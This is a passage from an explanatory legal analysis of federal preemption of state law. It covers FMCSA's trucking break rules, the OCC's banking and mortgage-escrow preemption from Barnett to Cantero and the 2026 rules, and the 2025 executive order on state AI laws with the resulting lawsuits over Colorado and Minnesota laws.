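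California's own defense of the rules also counted against it. The state's labor commissioner had told FMCSA that the breaks undoubtedly "promote driver and public safety", and the agency treated this as an admission that the rules were safety laws. To show a safety benefit, the state had to say that the rules prevented tired driving, but this weakened its argument that they were not about truck safety and so were outside the agency's power.

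The trucking industry had changed its position too. In a 2014 case under the 1994 act, the ATA had argued that nothing showed the break rules were meant to address motor vehicle safety, a purpose that might have brought them within the act's exception. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the drivers because the rules were not "related to" prices, routes or services. The FMCSA called the ATA's inconsistency irrelevant and added that "safety" need not have the same scope in the two statutes. Under that reading, the agency could preempt a state law as a safety rule even if the law did not qualify for the 1994 act's safety exception.

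The agency then made all three findings against California. It read "no safety benefit" to mean no benefit beyond that of the federal rules, and concluded that California's extra breaks added none. It argued that the literal reading would make the provision meaningless, because any stricter state law has at least the benefits of the federal one. That is true of a state law that tightens a federal requirement, but the statute also covers laws that are "additional to" federal regulations. Read literally, the provision would still apply to a state law requiring trucks to carry a form that nobody reads, because that law would have no safety benefit at all.

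FMCSA extended its decision to California's bus drivers in January 2020 and preempted Washington State's break rules for some truck drivers that November. It later asked for public comment on petitions to waive these decisions, including one from California.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision and deference

California's labor commissioner, unions and drivers challenged the 2018 determination, but a three-judge panel upheld it in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters, Local 2785 v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2021). Judge Bress, writing for the court, deferred under *Chevron* to the agency's new interpretation of "on commercial motor vehicle safety". The challengers cited *Wyeth*, in which the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's views on preemption. Bress replied that Congress had never authorized the FDA to preempt state law directly, but had expressly given this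 agency that power. The court also found it reasonable to conclude that California's rules burdened interstate commerce too much, which was enough to preempt them.

*Loper Bright* left the 2021 decision in place, but it would help another state challenge a similar determination elsewhere. A court would now have to decide for itself what "on commercial motor vehicle safety" means, and it could prefer the agency's 2008 interpretation. The finding about interstate commerce would be harder to challenge, because the statute leaves that judgment to the secretary.

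A state with a general labor law would therefore do best to argue that it is not a truck safety law. But that argument would make it harder for the state to invoke the safety exception if a trucking company also challenged the law under the 1994 act. The state would then have to show, as the drivers did in 2014, that the law is not related to prices, routes or services.

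## Banking: state consumer law, federal banks and Congress's correction of the regulator

In trucking, Congress expressly gave a federal agency the power to override some state safety laws. In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks, claimed a similar power over state consumer laws based on its general authority to write rules. States charter the other banks. In 2004 the OCC declared that national banks could disregard most state laws on mortgage lending. In 2010, after the mortgage crisis, Congress made such declarations harder to issue and easier to challenge. The OCC has nevertheless returned to preemption since 2025, partly by writing rules that permit banks to do what a state law restricts.

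A state law may bind a national bank even if the state can't enforce it against the bank. For example, a state's ban on discriminatory lending might apply to a national bank, but only a federal regulator could take action against the bank for breaking it.

### The *Barnett Bank* test

Federal law lets national banks sell insurance in small towns, but Florida prohibited many of them from doing so. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted Florida's ban, because Congress had given the banks a broad permission that did not depend on state law. The Court added that states may still regulate national banks if their laws do not "prevent or significantly interfere with" a bank's exercise of its powers.

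Those powers include the ones listed in federal statutes, such as making real estate loans, and the "incidental" powers a bank needs to carry on its business. Almost any consumer law interferes with them a little. If a state caps late fees at $25, for example, a bank that would have charged $40 loses $15 on each fee. Under *Barnett*, a court must decide whether that interference is significant.

The Court also wrote that federal grants of power to national banks ordinarily preempt contrary state law. The OCC concludes that the presumption against preemption does not apply to national banks, and the Ninth Circuit took the same view in 2002. States therefore start from a weaker position in banking than they did in most of the older cases on other subjects.

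### The 2004 rules and Georgia's lending law

In 2002 Georgia passed one of the country's strictest laws against predatory lending (loans on abusive terms that borrowers often cannot repay). The Georgia Fair Lending Act barred lenders from adding the cost of certain credit insurance to a home loan. For high-cost loans, it also restricted prepayment penalties and balloon payments (large sums due at the end of the loan) and required borrowers to get counseling first.

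National City, an Ohio banking company that owned the subprime lender First Franklin, asked the OCC whether its national bank had to comply with the Georgia law. In the summer of 2003, the OCC ordered that the law did not apply to national banks or their subsidiaries. In January 2004, it extended this reasoning nationwide by issuing rules that exempted national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their ability to fully exercise their federal powers.

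Georgia's counseling requirement shows how much the 2004 wording changed the test. A court applying *Barnett* would have asked how much the counseling cost, how long it delayed loans and whether it kept banks from lending. These questions no longer mattered under the 2004 wording, because requiring counseling before a loan sets a condition on lending.

The OCC said it was only summarizing the Supreme Court's older decisions, which do use words such as "impair". But *Barnett* had combined those decisions into a test that included the word "significantly", which the OCC omitted from its summary.

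The rules also listed subjects on which state law no longer applied to national banks' mortgage lending, including loan terms, disclosures, advertising and escrow accounts. A second list preserved state law on contracts, torts, crime, debt collection, property, taxes and zoning, but only to the extent that it affected banks' powers "incidentally". The exemption for generally applicable law therefore depended on each law's effects, which the OCC expected to judge.

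National banks were still subject to some rules on predatory lending. The OCC prohibited them from making loans based mainly on the home's foreclosure value, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. It also prohibited unfair and deceptive practices. These standards were much less detailed than Georgia's, and borrowers depended on the OCC to enforce them.

### State inspectors and state lawsuits

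Since the 1860s, federal law has reserved "visitorial" power over national banks largely to federal officials. The term comes from a sovereign's traditional right to inspect the corporations it charters, and it covers examining a bank's books and supervising its business. The statute makes an exception for powers "vested in the courts of justice".

In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Michigan could not supervise a national bank's mortgage subsidiary. The state required mortgage companies to register and submit to inspection. Wachovia Mortgage had registered, but it gave up its registration after becoming a subsidiary of a national bank. The Court held that federal law protects a national bank's mortgage business whether the bank conducts it directly or through a subsidiary that the OCC oversees.

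Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the subsidiary was an ordinary state corporation and that Congress had never exempted such companies from state law. *Watters* made it easier for a banking company to avoid state supervision, because it could place its mortgage lender under its national bank.

The states did better in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009). In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending data because public records suggested that the banks charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more. The OCC and a bank trade group sued to stop the inquiry. The OCC accepted that New York's ban on discriminatory lending applied to the banks, but under its regulations visitorial power included enforcing state law, so only the OCC could enforce the ban against them.

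The Court rejected that definition 5–4. Justice Scalia distinguished between supervising a corporation and suing it for breaking the law. A state attorney general can sue a national bank for breaking the law, but cannot subpoena it on their own authority. The OCC lost even though the Court applied *Chevron* deference, because its regulation treated ordinary law enforcement as supervision, which was not a reasonable reading of the statute.

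*Cuomo* let states sue national banks to enforce state law, but violations remained hard to discover. An attorney general who suspects discrimination must generally have enough evidence to file a suit before a court will order the bank to hand over its loan files, whereas a state bank examiner can ask a state-chartered bank for them. The ruling also did not help states enforce laws like Georgia's, because a state cannot sue under a law that federal law has displaced.

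### Did preemption worsen mortgage lending?

The 2004 rules created something close to a natural experiment. They exempted national banks, but not independent mortgage companies, from state predatory lending laws, and they changed little in states without such laws. If preemption affected lending, the effect should have been largest where a state had a strong law and national banks had a large share of the market.

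In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), the economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared counties in states with predatory lending laws. The difference between the tenth of counties where national banks were most prominent and the tenth where they were least prominent suggested that preemption had raised annual lending by 11 percent. They estimated that each 10 percent increase in lending raised house prices by 3.3 percent and employment in local services by 2.2 percent, before both fell sharply. Borrowers fell behind on their mortgages less often during the boom, when they could refinance or sell at a profit, but more often during the bust.

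*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, by Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White (2012), compared individual loans from national banks with those from lenders that still had to obey state law, before and after 2004. It found evidence that preemption increased the risk of default on national banks' loans in states with strong laws.

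The OCC's best reply was that national banks and their subsidiaries made only about a tenth of subprime loans in 2006, while companies outside its jurisdiction made most of the rest. It is therefore implausible that the 2004 rules caused the national crisis. But this does not rebut the county comparison, which measured what happened where national banks mattered most. Preemption also increased credit, as its supporters had promised, at least for a few years. Taken together, the studies suggest that preemption made the boom and the bust larger in some places, and that it was a contributing cause of the crisis rather than the main one.

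When Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, it concluded that aggressive preemption had contributed to the subprime collapse by leaving a regulatory vacuum, according to National Mortgage News' *Billions at stake as Supreme Court mulls interest on escrow*.

### What Congress changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act did not put national banks under state control. It limited how courts and the OCC may displace a "state consumer financial law", meaning one that directly and specifically regulates the terms of a consumer's financial transaction or account. The main limits are these:

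- **The *Barnett* test.** Federal banking law preempts a state consumer financial law only if the law prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's exercise of its powers, discriminates against national banks, or conflicts with another federal statute. Congress also said that federal banking law does not occupy the field.
- **Case-by-case findings.** The OCC must consider the effect of a particular state's law. It may cover other states' laws in the same decision if their terms are "substantively equivalent", but it must first consult the CFPB.
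- **Substantial evidence.** The record of the proceeding must contain substantial evidence that the state law fails the *Barnett* test.
- **Reduced deference.** A court must weigh the OCC's decision by how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. Congress thus denied these decisions *Chevron* deference fourteen years before *Loper Bright* ended it for every agency.
- **Periodic review.** The OCC must reconsider each decision at least every five years, after public comment, and publish a list of those in force every quarter.

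Congress also reversed *Watters*, so a national bank's subsidiary must obey state law like any other company. It wrote *Cuomo*'s holding on enforcement into the statute.

After 2010, a bank could therefore no longer avoid Georgia's counseling requirement by citing a general rule against state conditions on lending. For the bank to be exempt, the OCC would have had to examine the Georgia law, gather evidence about the interference and persuade a court that it was significant. A bank that lent through a subsidiary would have had to comply whatever the OCC found.

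### The list that survived

In July 2011 the OCC revised its rules to fit the new act. It removed the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept nearly all of its list of preempted subjects, including escrow accounts. It reasoned that *Barnett* had always been the governing standard, that the items on the list satisfied it, and that the act's requirements for evidence and case-by-case findings applied only to future decisions. The Treasury's own general counsel had objected that the proposal gave too little effect to the change Congress had made.

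The OCC was right that *Barnett* had been the standard even before Dodd-Frank, and the Supreme Court later agreed. But this makes the OCC's list harder to defend, because the agency had adopted the list under looser wording and had never shown, state by state, that the laws it covered interfered significantly with banking. Congress had required that showing for new decisions, and by keeping the old list the OCC avoided making it for most of the subjects that mattered.

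### *Cantero* and two percent interest

One of those subjects, interest on mortgage escrow accounts, reached the Supreme Court in 2024. Many mortgage lenders require borrowers to pay money each month into an escrow account, from which the lender pays their property taxes and insurance. This protects the lender, because unpaid taxes or an uninsured fire could destroy the value of the home that secures the loan. It also lets the lender use the borrower's money until those bills are due. Twelve states require lenders to pay interest on the money, and New York has set a minimum of 2 percent since 1974.

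The interest is usually small. At 2 percent, a borrower with an average balance of $3,000 would receive $60 a year. But after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, lenders held insurance payments of hundreds of thousands of dollars while homeowners rebuilt. A $300,000 payment earns $6,000 a year at the same rate.

Alex Cantero and other New York borrowers sued Bank of America for refusing to pay the interest. A trial judge ruled for them in 2019, but the Second Circuit reversed in 2022. It held that New York could not exercise any control over a federal banking power, because a state that may require 2 percent interest could in principle require a rate high enough to destroy the power. The court did not consider how much the 2 percent rule actually interfered with that power.

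Before taking the case, the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, for the Biden administration's opinion. She took a narrower view of preemption than the OCC had, according to bankregblog's *Biden Administration Embraces Narrower View of National Bank Act Preemption*. She argued that neither the Second Circuit nor the Ninth, which had upheld a similar California law in 2018, had applied the test that Dodd-Frank requires. She recommended waiting, but the Court took the case anyway, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported.

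In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Court unanimously threw out the Second Circuit's decision. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Dodd-Frank ruled out a test under which federal law preempts nearly every state law that regulates national banks. A court must instead make a "practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" and compare the state law with those in seven earlier cases.

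| Case | State law | Preempted? |
|---|---|---|
| *National Bank v. Commonwealth* (1869) | Kentucky's tax on bank stock | No |
| *McClellan v. Chipman* (1896) | Massachusetts's general ban on certain transfers by insolvent debtors | No |
| *First National Bank of San Jose v. California* (1923) | Transfer to the state of deposits inactive for over 20 years | Yes |
| *Anderson National Bank v. Luckett* (1944) | Kentucky's presumption, open to rebuttal, that owners had abandoned inactive deposits | No |
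| *Franklin National Bank v. New York* (1954) | Ban on the word "savings" in banks' advertisements | Yes |
| *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982) | California's limits on clauses that let a lender demand full repayment when a home is sold | Yes |
| *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996) | Florida's ban on insurance sales by banks | Yes |

The two cases on inactive deposits illustrate the method, because the Court expected two laws on the same subject to affect banking differently. It thought California's law might scare customers away by letting the state take their money merely because they had left it untouched. Kentucky's law let depositors prove that they still wanted their money, and it resembled the old common law on abandoned property.

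The Supreme Court did not decide whether federal law preempts New York's interest requirement or whether a bank must present evidence of interference. The second question became the main dispute in the lower courts. None of the seven laws set the price of a bank's product, so judges could choose quite different comparisons.

### Three appeals courts, two answers

The First Circuit ruled for borrowers in 2025 in *Conti v. Citizens Bank*, a case about Rhode Island's interest law. The court found that the state and federal rules did not directly conflict and that Citizens had not shown that paying the interest would significantly hamper its business in practice. The case was at an early stage, so the bank could still try to produce evidence.

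The Ninth Circuit also ruled for borrowers in October 2025, in *Kivett v. Flagstar Bank*, but mostly for a procedural reason. It had upheld California's law in 2018, and a three-judge panel can overrule such a precedent only if a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with it. Two of the judges thought that *Cantero* did not meet that standard. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that a law that alters a bank's prices interferes with its powers more than a limit on advertising does.

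On May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled for Bank of America in *Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.*, this time 2–1. Judge Park, writing for the majority, noted that New York's law targets lenders, unlike the generally applicable law that the Supreme Court upheld in *McClellan*. General laws on contracts, property and debt collection usually apply to national banks. The majority added that laws on fair lending and false advertising are also likely to survive preemption, because they apply general rules to banks.

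The majority then looked at two federal statutes. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act limits how much lenders may collect in escrow but does not require them to pay interest. The majority took this as a sign that Congress had left the rate to the banks. The Truth in Lending Act requires some borrowers to have escrow accounts, and it requires lenders to pay interest on those accounts if state law requires it. Bank of America's borrowers had a different kind of account. The majority inferred that because Congress had adopted state interest laws for one kind of account, it did not want them to apply to the other.

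That inference is doubtful. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress added the *Barnett* test and also told national banks to pay interest under state law on the accounts that it made compulsory. It is hard to see why Congress would have done so if it thought these payments would significantly interfere with the banks. More likely, it considered them an ordinary cost of doing business.

To judge the degree of interference, the majority compared New York's law to the ban on the word "savings". It reasoned that both laws limit a tool that banks need to use a larger power efficiently. It noted that between 2010 and 2020 the average rate on a one-year certificate of deposit ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 percent, well below New York's minimum. The majority did not require evidence that the law had reduced lending, because the Supreme Court had not relied on such evidence in any of the seven cases.

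Judge Pérez, dissenting, would have required proof that the law would materially discourage banks from offering escrow accounts or mortgages, or materially distort the other terms of their loans. The majority objected that the state would almost always win under this test. *Appeals Court Errs in Interest on Escrow Decision* (2026), a statement by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), sided with Pérez.

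The majority is right that the older cases relied on common sense more than data. But Florida's ban would obviously stop banks from selling insurance, whereas it is not obvious that banks will lend less because they owe a typical borrower $60 a year. To support such predictions, the majority cited a 1973 federal report in which lenders said that escrow accounts were costly, and the OCC's proposals of December 2025, which the agency had not yet adopted.

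### The OCC's two rules

The OCC published those proposals on December 30, 2025. That August, the Justice Department and the White House had asked businesses which state laws were harming the national economy, and bank trade groups had named the escrow laws. *OCC Proposals Confirm Federal Preemption of State Interest-on-Escrow Laws*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets the proposals as a return to the agency's more aggressive stance of the early 2000s. Speeches by Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, had also suggested such a return.

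The OCC adopted both rules on May 15, 2026, ten days after the Second Circuit's decision, and they took effect on June 18. The Escrow Powers Rule lets national banks decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts and what fees to charge. The second rule, *Preemption Determination* (2026), declares that federal law preempts New York's law and thirteen others with equivalent terms, from eleven states, Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

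The two rules work together. In the 1982 *Fidelity* case, a federal regulation had let savings institutions enforce a clause in their mortgages "at their option", and the Supreme Court held that California could not take that option away. The OCC has now written a similar option for escrow accounts, which it says also addresses the First Circuit's decision in *Conti*. That court had agreed that a state law is preempted if it directly conflicts with a freedom that federal law specifically grants, but at the time no regulation specifically granted national banks the freedom to pay no interest.

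The OCC's version of the *Barnett* test is also broad. Under it, a state law significantly interferes with a bank's powers if, at a minimum, it interferes with "critical flexibility" that federal law gives banks, makes a power less effective or efficient to use, or qualifies a power in an unusual way. Bank trade groups asked the agency to cover laws that "restrict" a bank's flexibility, not only those that "eliminate" it, and the final rule does so. Every regulation of a product restricts the seller's flexibility, so unless "critical" excludes many of these restrictions, this test comes close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Cantero*.

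The OCC denies that it has to show financial harm. It argues that if it did, whether a state law applied would depend on a bank's size, its location and economic conditions, so a law might bind one bank but not its neighbor, or bind a bank only in some years. This is a reasonable objection to a test based on each bank's profits, but a weaker reason to avoid data altogether, since the agency could have estimated the effect on a typical bank.

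In its determination, the OCC states that it relied on no technical studies or data, and argues that preemption is a legal question that the text of the laws and earlier cases can answer. But Dodd-Frank requires "substantial evidence" for the specific finding that a state law fails the *Barnett* test. If legal analysis alone is enough, that requirement adds almost nothing.

One commenter did offer evidence, a study of Iowa's repeal of its own interest requirement. Before the repeal, lenders had passed most of the interest on to borrowers through higher origination fees, and lower-income borrowers had paid more in extra fees than they received in interest. Fees fell substantially afterward, compared with similar states. The study is a good argument that such laws are unwise. But if lenders recovered the cost so easily, the law probably did not interfere much with their ability to lend.

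The OCC also had to explain the instruction in the Truth in Lending Act. It wrote that the act covers many kinds of lenders, and that Congress meant state interest laws to keep applying to lenders other than national banks. The Second Circuit had read the same words to require national banks to pay the interest on the accounts the act covers. The OCC relies on that court's decision but disagrees with its reading of the act, which was central to the court's reasoning.

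### The same method in Illinois

The OCC used a similar pair of measures against Illinois in the spring of 2026. When a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank pays the customer's bank an interchange fee, and the merchant ultimately bears the cost. The Illinois Interchange Fee Prohibition Act bars this fee on taxes and tips. On a $100 restaurant meal with $10 in tax and a $20 tip, a 2 percent fee would fall from $2.60 to $2.00.

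A federal district court upheld the core of the Illinois law in February 2026. According to WBK's *Litigation Developments*, the court reasoned that card networks such as Visa set the fees, so the law did not interfere with a power of the banks. In April, while the banks' appeal was pending, the OCC amended the regulation the court had relied on to give national banks the power to charge fees even if a third party sets them. At the same time, the OCC's *Order Preempting the Illinois Interchange Fee Prohibition Act* (2026) declared that federal law preempts the Illinois act.

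Both measures took effect as "interim final" actions, which an agency issues before it considers public comments. On May 8 the Seventh Circuit vacated the district court's ruling in favor of Illinois and told that court to consider the measures, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *OCC Preempts Illinois Interchange Fee Law* (2026). The appeals court did not decide whether the measures were valid.

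Congress's limits apply to decisions that a state consumer law is preempted, but not expressly to a rule that merely describes what a national bank may do. If the OCC can define a power to include freedom from a particular state requirement, and then find that the requirement interferes with that power, it can satisfy the *Barnett* test without showing much about banking in practice. A court could prevent this by deciding for itself whether Congress granted the power in those terms, as *Loper Bright* requires unless Congress left the matter to the agency. The OCC will point out that the real estate lending statute lets it set "restrictions and requirements" for national banks' loans, but a rule that frees banks from a state's restriction is not obviously a restriction or a requirement.

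### The states' lawsuit and the Supreme Court

Ten of the twelve states whose laws the OCC preempted, all but Utah and Wisconsin, sued on August 11, 2026, in federal court in Oregon. According to Hinshaw's *Ten State Attorneys General Seek to Invalidate OCC Mortgage Escrow Rule* (2026), the states argue that the OCC invented a new banking power solely to preempt their laws, misapplied *Barnett*, lacked substantial evidence and did not examine each law separately. Law360's *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit* reported that the OCC asked the court to dismiss the case or move it elsewhere, which the states oppose.

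They also object that the rules distort competition. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues to Block Trump Administration's Unlawful Handout* (2026) points out that smaller, state-chartered banks must still pay the 2 percent. Banks answer that a national lender should not have to follow a different price rule in each state. Both complaints are fair and result from having two systems of bank charters. Congress could remove the disadvantage by exempting every lender or none.

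Both Republican and Democratic states object to the OCC's position. New York and Iowa led 26 states and the District of Columbia in asking the Supreme Court to hear the New York borrowers' appeal. On October 5, 2026, the justices invited the Solicitor General to give the government's views on the California case, according to the Supreme Court's *Flagstar Bank, N.A., Petitioner v. William Kivett, et al* (2026) docket. The Trump administration's answer may well differ from the one the Court received in 2023, since the government now has the OCC's rules to defend.

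If the Court takes a case, it could decide whether the escrow laws interfere significantly with the powers that Congress itself gave national banks. A ruling for the borrowers on that ground would undercut the OCC's determination, but the agency could still argue that its Escrow Powers Rule directly conflicts with the state laws. The states would then also need the Oregon court to strike down that rule. National Mortgage News reported that many national banks, including Bank of America, were still paying the interest in June 2026 in states that require it.

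## The 2025 executive order on state AI laws and its exemptions

The executive order on state AI laws that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, lists subjects to leave to the states, including child safety, but the list limits only what the White House may propose to Congress. It doesn't stop the Justice Department from challenging a child safety law in court, or other agencies from acting against one. In banking, by contrast, Congress wrote limits on preemption into a statute, and states can sue when a regulator exceeds them. Agencies have carried out only part of the executive order. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado, which then replaced its law. It also filed its views in a suit against Minnesota, whose law an appeals court has put on hold.

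### What the order directs

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it federal policy to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It then gives officials the following tasks:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 |
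| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Deny part of the BEAD broadband money to states with listed laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Consider making other discretionary grants depend on a state's AI laws | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
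| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | White House advisers on AI and science | Draft a recommendation for a federal law that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None |

Commerce's list determines which states lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication. The list must at least include state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The task force doesn't have to wait for the list, because section 3 lets it challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy and that the Attorney General considers unlawful.

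### What section 8(b) protects

Under section 8(b), the legislative recommendation may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on three subjects: child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The section also exempts "other topics as shall be determined" but does not specify who will determine them.

These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, and Sections 3 through 7 contain none. If a state required chatbot companies to verify every user's age, the White House could not recommend preempting that law if it counted as a child safety protection. The Justice Department could still sue the state, Commerce could list the law as onerous, and the state could lose grant money because of it. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that created the task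 force on January 9, repeats the order's grounds for suing states but none of its exemptions.

Some published summaries give section 8(b) a broader reading. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes child safety as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". According to CBCF's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in an online tracker of executive orders, the order permits states to pass stricter AI laws than the federal framework only on the listed subjects. But the order neither permits nor forbids any state law. A legislator who relied on either summary might wrongly assume a child safety bill was safe from a federal lawsuit.

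The exemptions are a weak limit even on the recommendation. Under section 9, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a state could not sue if the White House ignored section 8(b). Congress is free to preempt more than the White House recommends. The exemptions cover only "otherwise lawful" state laws, which leaves out any child safety law that violates the Constitution. The data center exemption excludes "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the White House may still propose federal permitting rules that override state ones.

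### The case against a patchwork

Section 1 of the order makes three complaints about state AI laws: they create 50 different regulatory regimes, which are especially hard on start-ups; some force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The order presents these problems as a handicap in a race with foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump has argued it is too risky to let states complicate the rules for an industry that is spending trillions of dollars, and that critics in both parties worried that blocking state regulation would benefit large AI companies that face little oversight.

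The volume of state legislation gives the first complaint some support. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count cited by S&P Global. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress made a related argument that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. This implies that people would lose less protection if AI-specific state laws disappeared.

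The argument about compliance is strongest for rules on how companies build and test models, because a developer usually offers the same model nationwide. If three states each required a slightly different safety test, a start-up would have to test one model three times, perhaps with little gain in safety. The argument is weaker for rules on particular uses of AI, such as election deepfakes or software that sets rents, because businesses already follow different state laws on campaigning and housing.

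The administration objects to the burden of state laws at least as much as to their variety, so the wish for uniformity does not explain the whole order either. Fifty identical strict laws would not be a patchwork, but they would still conflict with a "minimally burdensome" policy. Section 4 also lets Commerce identify state laws that promote innovation, without requiring those laws to resemble one another.

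### Colorado and the equal protection theory

The Justice Department's first case was against Colorado's SB24-205, a 2024 law due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The law required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as those on hiring, mortgages and college admissions, to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" and make certain disclosures.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9. It argued that an AI model is a form of expression protected by the First Amendment, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It also claimed that the law was too vague and regulated conduct outside the state. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge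 to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts how states may treat people differently because of characteristics such as race and sex. When it announced its intervention, the Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact, where a neutral practice hurts one group more than another. It also objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or redress historic discrimination.

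Suppose an AI hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. It recommends 50 of every 100 men but only 35 of every 100 women, because more of the women took time off to raise children. To avoid liability, the developer might have to change how the tool scores those gaps. In the department's view, requiring this change compels the developer to discriminate, because the developer must adjust the results with applicants' sex in mind.

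The objection to the diversity exemption is easier to defend, because the exemption openly treated some discrimination as lawful. But a state could answer it by deleting the exemption. The objection to disparate impact would also apply well beyond AI, since federal employment law has long allowed similar claims. A developer can also reduce disparate impact without classifying anyone, for instance by dropping a factor that does not predict who will do the job well. Neither objection obviously applies to state laws that are not about discrimination, such as those that require reporting dangerous incidents.

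Colorado replaced its law before the court decided any of this. On April 27 a magistrate judge ordered that the state would not enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). All the parties had asked to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops mandatory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The federal government thus got much of what it wanted without winning its constitutional argument. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because the parties already thought the law might be replaced when the Justice Department joined the case.

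### Minnesota and the First Amendment

Minnesota's law is a better test of whether section 8(b) restrains the Justice Department. HF 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026, prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users "nudify" photographs. It covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original photo did not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. All but one member of the legislature supported the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

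xAI sued in July, claiming that Minnesota's law is an overbroad restriction on speech. Courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and can strike down a law that covers too much protected speech along with what the state may ban. xAI argued that the law makes a company liable whether or not it knew about an image or meant to allow it. That strengthens the free speech claim, because a company that faces $500,000 for one failure of its filters has a reason to block many lawful images too. Minnesota also has a strong interest in the law, which it adopted to combat what it called a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material generated by products such as xAI's Grok Imagine.

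On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case it has not joined. According to *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department took no position on whether to block the law. It argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

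Minnesota could fairly describe its ban as a child safety protection, although the ban also covers images of adults. The exemption in section 8(b), however, applies only to the recommendation to Congress. If it also applied to litigation, the department would at least have had to explain why it did not cover Minnesota's law.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, but he did not discuss whether its First Amendment claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the order is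 a bad sign for Minnesota. But the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it offers other states little guidance on how to write a similar law.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI group, the Super Intelligence Task Force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its stated purpose is to stop "bad actors" from manipulating the technology, not to challenge state laws.

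### Interstate commerce after the pork case

An exemption from preemption does not protect a state law that violates the Constitution. If Congress copied the order's child safety exemption into a statute, xAI could still bring its First Amendment claim against Minnesota.

The first ground the order gives for suing a state is that its law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. The theory suits AI in one respect, because a California law may force a Texas company that offers one model nationwide to redesign it for everyone.

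The Supreme Court made this claim much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very tight confinement. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farms elsewhere. Producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. The law treated California farmers the same way as those elsewhere, and a company that chooses to sell in a state must normally follow that state's rules on what it sells there.

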